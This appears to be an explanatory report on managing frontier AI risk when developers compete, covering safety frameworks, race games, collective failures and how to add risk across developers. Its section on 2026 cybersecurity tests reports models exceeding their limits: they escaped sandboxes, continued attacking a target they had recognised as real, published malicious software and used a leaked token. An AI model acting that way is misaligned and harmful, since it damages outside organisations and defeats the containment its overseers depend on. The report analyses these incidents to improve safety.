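# Managing the risks of advanced AI when several developers or states compete

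## What risk management involves when several developers compete

Risk management for advanced AI means identifying how AI systems could do serious harm, estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be, and reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Most of this work happens within individual companies. A frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, tests its own models and chooses its own protections. But the danger to everyone else depends on what all frontier developers do, and each considers the others when making its choices. Managing the joint risk therefore requires good practice at each company, an understanding of how rivals respond, and a way to get them to hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

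Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The safety rules for this competition are mostly voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of this practice into law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers still measure risk against different baselines, and that some use competitors' models.

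### One developer's cycle

The basic risk management procedure comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the international standard ISO 31000 gives a general version of it. An organisation first decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with the limit it set. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it and assesses it again. It keeps monitoring the risk after release, because conditions change and forecasts turn out wrong.

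Ziosi and colleagues illustrate the steps with a criminal group of moderate means that uses an AI model to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages, and then holds small firms' data to ransom. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks such a scenario into three quantities: how often someone attempts it, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm follows. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the expected damage is $4 million a year. With AI, they make 3,000 attempts and 4% succeed, which raises the expected damage to $24 million. A developer that had set a limit of $10 million would have to add protections, perhaps a filter that blocks requests for malicious software, and recalculate. If recorded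 losses later stayed flat, the developer would have reason to review its estimate.

Few frontier developers work out anything like this. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and AI has no comparable figure. Safety frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further, and should pause if it cannot supply them.

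When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, for example, it applied its stricter protections even though it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for them, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the most prominent early frameworks, and thirteen more developers promised to publish their own at the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes the frameworks as typically covering a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with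 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score, and a young field would probably do badly against standards that aviation took decades to build. The most important weakness is that every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it is willing to accept, and the frameworks use thresholds in place of a stated limit.

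They also describe only the model. How much harm an ability leads to depends on who has access to it and what other tools those people could use. Rivals' models are a large part of those tools.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model, a developer or the industry poses. Marginal risk is the risk added relative to a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result greatly. In the ransom example, suppose that a rival's model had already raised the yearly damage from $4 million to $22 million before the developer's own release raised it to $24 million. The increase is $20 million relative to a world without modern AI, but $2 million relative to a world that already contains the rival's model. The developer could publish only the smaller figure without saying anything false.

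There are decent reasons to use marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them, so the increase in risk is usually easier to estimate than the total. Ransom attacks also existed before AI, and it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk for harms of this sort, but with the increase expressed as an amount rather than a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

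*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline fixed before modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The second baseline rises as more dangerous models are released, so each new model can look safe while the accumulated risk becomes unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if a company may also count models its rivals have yet to release, each company can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

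### Why a developer stops short

A developer that measured everything correctly might still choose too little safety. One cause is a negative externality, a harm to people outside a transaction, which the party causing it does not pay for. For example, a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect AI to produce many such harms, some too diffuse to attribute to any one company and some too large for a company or its insurer to cover.

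A hypothetical developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion because it cannot lose more than it owns. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss by at most $500 million. If the safeguard cost $3 billion, society should want it, but a developer that considered only its own finances would decline it.

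Tests and safeguards slow a release. When developers compete, a company that skips them moves ahead of a more careful one, which gives the careful company a reason to skip them too. Askell and colleagues describe the end point of this process, where developers have given up so much safety that even winning is barely worth it.

Askell and colleagues' argument depends on speed being valuable, and they acknowledge that it may not be. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that entering second is often more profitable. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this. Drug companies race each other too, and their industry has not abandoned safety testing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made failures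 expensive for the firms that cause them. If they are right, competition alone does not determine the outcome in AI, which also depends a good deal on what each developer stands to gain from cutting safety.

### Two games that look alike

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes that not cooperating is in its own interest. Two quite different games fit this description. In both, two developers, A and B, choose at the same time whether to keep their safeguards or cut safety for speed. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

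The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts safety** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 5 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both kept their safeguards. This outcome is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which neither actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

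Changing one payoff produces the assurance game. If only one developer cuts safety, it now gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it believes its own unsafe model could ruin it, or because its lead would be short.

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts safety** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to keep its safeguards if B does, since 3 beats 2, and prefers to cut them if B cuts. There are two equilibria, one where both developers keep their safeguards and one where both cut them, and both developers prefer the first. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, treated the two problems together. Philosophers often call the assurance game a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's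 Dilemma* covers both games.

Seeing two developers cut safety does not show which game they are in, but the remedy depends on the game. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep its safeguards. Askell and colleagues give the general condition for A to keep its own: p times the payoff from joint restraint, plus (1 − p) times the payoff from lone restraint, must exceed p times the payoff from lone cutting, plus (1 − p) times the payoff from joint cutting. In the assurance table this is 3p > 2p + (1 − p), which holds when p is above one half. Anything that credibly raises p, such as published test results or outside inspection, can therefore be enough to make A keep its safeguards. If the payoff from lone restraint were −2 instead of 0, p would have to be above 75%.

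In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p makes keeping safeguards the better choice for A. Even if A is certain that B will keep its safeguards, A gets 5 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them, so reassurance about B doesn't help. Changing the payoffs does. A penalty of 3 on any developer that cuts safety turns the 5 into 2 and the 1 into −2, which makes keeping safeguards the better choice whatever the rival does. But someone has to detect the cutting and have the power to impose the penalty, and the penalty has to be large enough. California's SB-53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. If a lead is worth billions, a fine of that size hardly changes the payoffs.

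Real competitors may assess the payoffs differently. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the assurance game. A will cut. If B knows this, it will cut too, because it gets 1 by cutting and 0 by holding back, although it would gladly have held back alongside a like-minded rival. One developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can therefore lead another that takes it seriously to abandon its restraint, and better information about each other's motives makes this more likely.

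Having more rivals can also make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that a careful developer has seven rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep its safeguards, and that a single lapse by any of them leaves the careful developer with the payoff from lone restraint. The chance that all seven keep their safeguards is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, just short of the one half that the assurance table requires. General restraint therefore fails in this example even though every developer prefers it and almost all intend it.

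Because developers compete again with every generation of models, the prospect of retaliation can make a prisoner's dilemma behave much more like an assurance game, and rivals can do some of the enforcement themselves. To do so, they need to see whether others have cut back on safety, which is often unclear from outside, and they need enough rounds for retaliation to matter. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played only once. They leave open whether AI development is a collective action problem and, if so, how serious it is.

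### Who can change the payoffs

Companies can try to manage the joint risk individually or through common rules, and states can do so through agreements with each other. One company's policy can raise rivals' trust by showing them what it is doing, but it cannot change what they would gain by cutting safety. Common rules can change that gain if someone enforces them. Askell and colleagues compare two industry schemes in the United States: the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the institute more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can impose real sanctions. States have no regulator above them, so they have to rely on verification, meaning inspection or technical checks that the others are keeping the agreement, and on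 whatever each can do in response if others break it.

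## Identifying failures that no single developer causes alone

A company writing a safety framework usually starts by asking what its own model can do, who might misuse it and how it might malfunction. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI similarly, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy. Such lists easily leave out collective failures, which are harms that arise when the actions of several developers combine or provoke one another, even if each developer has followed its own framework.

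An analyst can find such failures by starting from a harm and working backwards. This means naming everyone whose actions contributed, tracing the steps from those actions to the harm, looking for an observable early sign, and asking who could interrupt those steps. It helps to imagine that one developer behaved perfectly while everyone else carried on as before. In the ransom example, a perfect filter at one company would reduce losses very little if the criminals could move to a rival's model, so the rival is part of the causal path. An early sign would be customers banned by one company turning up at the other, and the companies could prevent some of the harm by telling each other whom they have banned.

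### Incentives and accountability

People often divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure*, argue that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm and away from the conditions that made it likely. They call risks that come from those conditions structural. One of their examples is an apparent technical accident, the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's engineers had disabled an emergency braking system, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the worry that a jerky ride would compare badly with rivals' cars. AI can also change the conditions themselves. If it made hidden nuclear forces easier to find, it could weaken deterrence between states even if no system malfunctioned and nobody misused one.

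*TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. The six types are diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than the creators expected, effects worse than they expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states. The paper illustrates diffusion of responsibility with a fictional "production web", in which competing companies automate their management and production step by step. The companies end up trading mostly with each other and using up resources that people need, and no particular company is to blame.

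For the same race, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach suggests using penalties and information to change the incentives, while Critch and Russell's suggests identifying the people who should answer for the result. A developer that knowingly accepts a harm for profit shows wilful indifference, even if its rivals do the same and nobody can separate its share of the damage from theirs. An analyst who used only the structural description could judge that developer too leniently.

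### Failures between AI systems

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, study a narrower subject, the interaction of AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with some autonomy. They leave out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single system. What remains falls into three failure modes, depending on whether the agents share an objective and whether people want them to cooperate:

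- Miscoordination happens when agents with the same objective still fail to act together.
- Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.
- Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as pricing programs that keep prices high at customers' expense.

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but together the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the special training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better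 at communicating, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as systems become more capable. In one study they cite, five language models each controlled simulated nations in a military crisis game, and all five showed some form of escalation. In another, German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms increased their margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures, and Hammond and colleagues note that none is specific to AI. Four apply to competing developers with little change:

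- Information asymmetries: a developer cannot see whether a rival has cut its tests.
- Commitment problems: a rival's promise to hold back is hard to believe.
- Selection pressures: investors and customers may reward the developer that moves fastest.
- Destabilising dynamics: developers that keep adapting to each other can set off a feedback loop.

Network effects among AI agents include errors that spread from one system to the next. The kind that also applies to developers is correlated failure, where companies with the same practices fail in the same way. The last two factors, emergent agency and multi-agent security, mainly concern the systems themselves. Emergent agency occurs when harmless components combine into something with new abilities or goals, and multi-agent security covers attacks by and on groups of agents.

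Of the failure modes, conflict applies best to competing developers, and the prisoner's dilemma between two of them is one example. Even the bad outcome of the assurance game counts as conflict under this definition, because the developers' preferences are not identical. True miscoordination between rivals is rarer. Collusion is harder to apply, because an agreement between competitors to slow down may be what the public needs, even though a competition authority could see it as a cartel.

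Different developers' systems sometimes affect each other directly. OpenAI (2026) described a July 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Another developer's agent had left an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in public view, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found and used it. The consequences were minor, but a developer that tests its model alone will not encounter what another company's agent has left behind.

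### Erosion and accumulation

Mutual erosion of safety occurs when each developer's cuts to safety give its rivals a reason to make cuts too. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Such a change would be one step in this process, but the report does not show that Google's testing got worse or that OpenAI reacted in turn.

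Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In games of this type, once one agent takes too much, the others often respond by taking more. Unlike these agents, companies are subject to laws, have reputations to protect and keep long records of how others have behaved. The result is therefore at most a reason to watch for the same pattern among companies, which formal race models are meant to explain.

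Testing time is one thing to watch. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for the company's evaluations of frontier models, which usually involve thousands of simulations. Irregular does not attribute the short schedule to competition. A single figure cannot show a trend, but a public record of testing times across developers could show one.

Small concessions can also add up when developers act independently. Suppose that ten developers each produce a tenth of all AI-generated images, and all of them add a watermark. If one drops the watermark because customers dislike it, 90% of the images still carry one. If the others eventually do the same for the same reason, checking for a watermark becomes useless, even though each decision affected only a tenth of the images. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes gradual harms of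 this sort, such as the growing difficulty of telling truth from fiction, as systemic risks, and notes that they can occur without any single system behaving badly. Letting developers see each other's safeguards may slow the weakening that happens when they react to one another, but it does little to stop independent concessions from adding up unless someone also tracks their combined effect.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

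A group can also do harm even when nobody in it is selfish or in a hurry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors with the same aims, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each actor estimates the value of the step, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic actor favours it, and the chance of a harmful step grows with the number of actors, even if their estimates are right on average.

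Suppose seven developers with similar models are each deciding whether to publish their model's weights for anyone to download, and publication would do more harm than good. Six recognize this, but the seventh overestimates the benefits and publishes, and it cannot recall the copies afterwards. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is slightly over 50%, as with the seven rivals in the assurance game.

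Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that actors share their evidence before deciding, follow a group decision such as a majority vote, or doubt their own judgement more when others in the same position have held back. However, deferring to others can also stop the one actor who is right. If any single actor can block a step, the problem reverses, and the most pessimistic actor decides for everyone. The model fits AI imperfectly because a developer that publishes may gain customers as well as do what it believes is good for the world. Better evidence corrects a mistaken estimate of that good but doesn't remove the commercial motive.

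### Safe models in combination

Someone who wants to do harm can combine models from different developers, even when each model is safe on its own. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this on writing code with a deliberate security flaw, a task that a strong model would refuse and a weak model could not do well. They had the strong model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, write secure code, which is a harmless request. The weaker model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, then edited the code to insert the flaw. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded 3% alone.

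In another test, one model made a harmless image and a second model edited it into an explicit one. In a more automated version, a weak model proposed harmless questions related to a malicious task, passed them to a strong model and used the answers to complete the task.

These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method works only when the willing model lacks a skill that the refusing model has. As freely available models improve, criminals will be able to do some tasks without a stronger model and will use combinations for harder ones. A stricter filter would not easily solve the problem, because the strong model's developer sees only an ordinary request for good code. The developer could learn more by testing what its model adds to the weaker models that an attacker already has, and by comparing reports of abuse with other companies.

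### One contractor and four developers

A common-cause failure occurs when several developers fail together because they share a supplier, a method or an assumption. The company Irregular tests frontier models' hacking skills before release. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. During these exercises in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

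Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's statement are the most detailed accounts from developers. Hamit (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson's account in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, and Xinhua quotes a Google security executive's account in *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* adds details from the *Wall Street Journal*.

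| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First public statement** | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August | 18 September |
| **How the developer learned of it** | Reviewed its own test records | Irregular told it on 29 July | Irregular told it | Irregular told it in late July, according to press reports |
| **Real targets** | Three organisations | One website described | One outside service | Three companies' websites |
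| **Fictional target shared a real name** | In one of three scenarios | In one test | Not stated | Yes, according to press reports |
| **What the model did after signs that the target was real** | One continued, one concluded it was in a simulation, one stopped | Not stated | Not stated | Stopped, according to Google |

All four cases involved the same contractor and an internet connection that should not have been there. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that the models' instructions ruled out internet access. Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company's name matched a real domain. Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of its incidents. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research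 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The open connection is therefore a more likely common cause than the matching name.

The breaches also happened partly because Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have checked the connections and the test records more carefully. The breaches were also hard to spot. Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, and Irregular reports that the breaches usually came late in a simulation, among records already full of legitimate attacks.

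Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, whereas Google reports that Gemini stopped. A fault in the test environment explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they then behaved differently. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from a few uncontrolled cases.

Two other incidents that summer looked similar but had different causes. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluators had deliberately switched on internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes. An analyst who attributed all of these incidents to Irregular would miss two separate problems. The four Irregular cases are not independent, so counting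 them as if they were would overstate how much evidence they give about the models. Counting is also difficult because Irregular gave no total number of incidents, according to The Record.

One developer's disclosure can prompt a rival to look for similar failures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) states that Irregular told all four developers, but by Anthropic's account, Anthropic alerted Irregular. Google made no public statement until the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it in September. According to Asianet Newsable, Google's reasoning was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time. But Google's silence kept other developers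 from learning that a fourth company's tests had failed in the same way.

### A list of collective failures

The table lists these mechanisms and three more that the cases suggest. The early signs are proposals, and nobody has shown that they reliably predict harm.

| Failure | Actors | Causal path | Early sign | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual erosion of safety | Frontier developers | One cuts its tests, rivals respond, and each response justifies another | Test periods shrink after rivals' releases | Developers acting together, or a regulator that sets a minimum |
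| Accumulated concessions | Many developers and their customers | Each makes a small exception and nobody tracks the total | Exceptions multiply while every company stays within its own limit | An industry body or regulator that adds them up |
| Unilateralist's curse | Developers with similar models | The most optimistic takes a step that affects everyone | One developer plans a release that most of its peers have rejected | Peers that share evidence first, or a licensing authority |
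| Combined misuse | An attacker and two or more developers | The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless | Linked requests appear on several services | Developers that test combinations and share abuse reports |
| Common-cause failure | Developers and a shared supplier | One fault enters several companies' work | One of the supplier's customers reports an incident | The supplier, or customers that check its work |
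| Late warning | A company that knows of a fault and others exposed to it | The company stays silent and others repeat the mistake | Related incidents come to light separately, weeks apart | The company itself, or a regulator that requires prompt reporting |
| Conflict between deployed agents | Developers and the organisations that use their agents | Agents provoke each other faster than people can step in | Agents escalate in joint simulations | Developers that test together, and users that keep people in control |
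| Collusion between AI systems | Companies that use AI to set prices, and its suppliers | The systems learn that high prices pay, without anyone telling them to | Margins rise after several competitors adopt such systems | Competition authorities and the companies themselves |

The main weakness of such a list is its overlapping categories. Competitive pressure could lead several developers to skip the same check on a supplier, which would be both mutual erosion and a common-cause failure. The Irregular incidents are accidents with a structural background in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms. They could count as diffused responsibility or as effects worse than expected in Critch and Russell's. Hammond and colleagues might exclude them, since one model in a badly configured test could have done the same thing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites their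 work but divides multi-agent risks differently, with separate entries for cascading failures and leaked information. Grey and Segerie report that many of more than 1,600 documented AI risks do not fit neatly into one category.

The table also gives no probabilities. Rising petrol prices take up as much space as a race that ends in catastrophe, and splitting a row in two would lengthen the table without increasing the risk. To compare the entries or add them up, an analyst first has to define outcomes that do not overlap, then estimate how likely each is and how strongly one developer's failure is linked to another's.

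## Adding up risk across developers and setting limits

### From one developer to the industry

Take a single outcome, an accident with a developer's model that kills thousands of people, and suppose that each of n developers has the same probability p of causing one in a given year. Suppose also that the accidents are independent, meaning that one developer's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely. Each developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

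1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of failure per year. The chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Over five years, there are 25 chances to fail, and the total risk is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22.2%. If the developers' risks differ, the analyst multiplies their individual chances of staying safe and subtracts the result from 1. One developer at 3% and four at 0.5% also give a yearly risk of 4.9%, but most of it comes from one company. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same formula on a smaller scale, for an attacker who can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw.

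The same calculation can turn a limit for the whole industry into a limit for each developer. If society would accept a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from the whole industry, each of five developers posing equal risk can contribute only 1 − 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.2%. A developer that set its own limit at 1% could use up the entire allowance.

Limits that apply to each company separately can allow much more total risk than they appear to. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, below 1% per month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as a cap on each company's hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year,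 and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If five companies with independent risks all operated at the cap, their hazards would add up to 0.6 over the year, and the probability would be about 45%, even though every company complied with the limit. The 1% figure is only an example, and it is a maximum, so the actual risk could be lower.

### When failures share a cause

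Developers are not fully independent. For example, four of them relied on the same testing contractor. Suppose that half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a single shared cause, such as a safety method all five use, that would make them all fail together. A catastrophe could then start in six independent ways: from the shared cause or from one of five private ones, each with a yearly probability of 0.5%. The total yearly risk is 1 − 0.995^6, or about 3.0%. The table compares this with the two extremes, again using invented numbers.

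| | No shared cause | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one developer fails** | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| **Two or more fail** | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| **All five fail** | 1 in 10 billion | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| **Average number of failures a year** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Although no developer is any safer, the total falls from left to right because the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer, worse years. A regulator that watched only the top row would record an improvement if all five developers switched to the same safety method.

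Whether a shared cause of failure makes the overall risk worse depends on how much more damage a joint failure does than a single one. Suppose one failure costs $10 billion but five at once cost $200 billion, because no unaffected developer is left to help contain the damage. If half the risk is shared, the chance of any catastrophe falls by more than a third, but the expected loss rises from about $500 million a year to about $1.25 billion. If a single failure would end civilisation, however, a second adds no further harm, so the lower chance of catastrophe is a real improvement.

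However strongly the failures are linked, the total risk is at least the riskiest developer's own probability and at most the sum of all the developers' probabilities. Limiting five developers to exactly 0.2% each therefore keeps the industry's total within 1% in every case, but it doesn't prevent joint failures.

Misuse is harder to add up than accidents because the same criminals can appear in several developers' estimates. In the earlier ransom example, yearly damage was $4 million without AI, $22 million with a rival's model and $24 million with both models. Suppose the developer's own model alone would also have raised the damage to $22 million. If each company compares its model with a world without AI, each reports an increase of $18 million, for a total of $36 million. If each compares it with a world that already has the other model, each reports $2 million, for a total of $4 million.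 Together, the models actually add $20 million. Finding that figure requires an estimate of the damage with all the models available at once, which neither company's report includes.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

How much one developer's extra care helps everyone else depends on how the separate efforts combine. Economists who study public goods often use three simple structures. Suppose that five developers' safety efforts rate 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 out of 10:

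- In a sum, the group has 34 points, and an extra point from anyone raises the total.
- With a weakest link, the group is only as safe as its worst member, at 2, and improvements elsewhere achieve nothing.
- With a best shot, everyone benefits from the highest effort, the 9, and only a developer that exceeds it makes the group safer.

When each developer's probability of causing an accident is small, the probability of an accident somewhere in the industry is close to the sum of the individual probabilities. Lowering any one developer's probability by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the total by almost as much, so the cheapest improvements are worth making first, whichever developer they are at. Because accidents are a negative externality, every developer tends to do too little to prevent them.

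Theft and misuse are closer to a weakest-link problem, because attackers can choose their target. A thief who needs one powerful model will try the company with the poorest security, so extra security at the best-protected company only makes the others more attractive targets. Anterola and colleagues note that developers recognise this dependence. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, acknowledges that it will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection. But the weakest company matters only if its model is good enough for the attack, and attackers don't always know which company is weakest. The incentives also differ from those for preventing accidents. A developer gains little by making its security much better than the others', but it may gladly match theirs, as in the assurance game. The best-protected company may even reduce the risk more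 by helping the weakest one with its security than by improving its own.

Defensive research can be a best-shot problem. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect hidden sabotage by a model and publishes it, the rest can use the method without repeating the work. But each developer may wait for another to fund the research, or the discoverer may keep the method secret as a competitive advantage. Gan describes another AI Futures Project proposal that would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, 25% in the example, to published safety research. Publication alone isn't enough, because a developer that never adopts the new method remains an easy target for thieves and criminals.

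### Limits for society and for one developer

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and found that regulators in these older industries commonly define acceptable risk, and operators have to show that they meet the standard. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, requires operators to keep the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

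AI has no agreed equivalent. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures define how large a harm must be but set no limit on its probability. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Each company therefore sets its own limits. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers they assessed had documented a process for doing so.

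*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports from a survey of 166 experts that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. A company that sets its own limit has a conflict of interest and no particular reason to set the limit low enough to allow for its rivals' risks. *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) notes that discussions usually focus on individual companies' procedures, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.

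*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. Even in a scenario where companies and governments adopted cost-effective mitigations, the experts' combined estimates put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them. A 10% probability over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. If that figure were a limit for the whole industry, it would allow about 2.1% a year, or roughly 0.4% a year for each of five independent developers.

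The expert estimates cannot be put directly into the formula. Twenty-four independent risks at 5% each would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the categories overlap, so a single disaster could count under several. The experts may also be too pessimistic. Their estimates agreed with those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of about ten.

### Dividing a total

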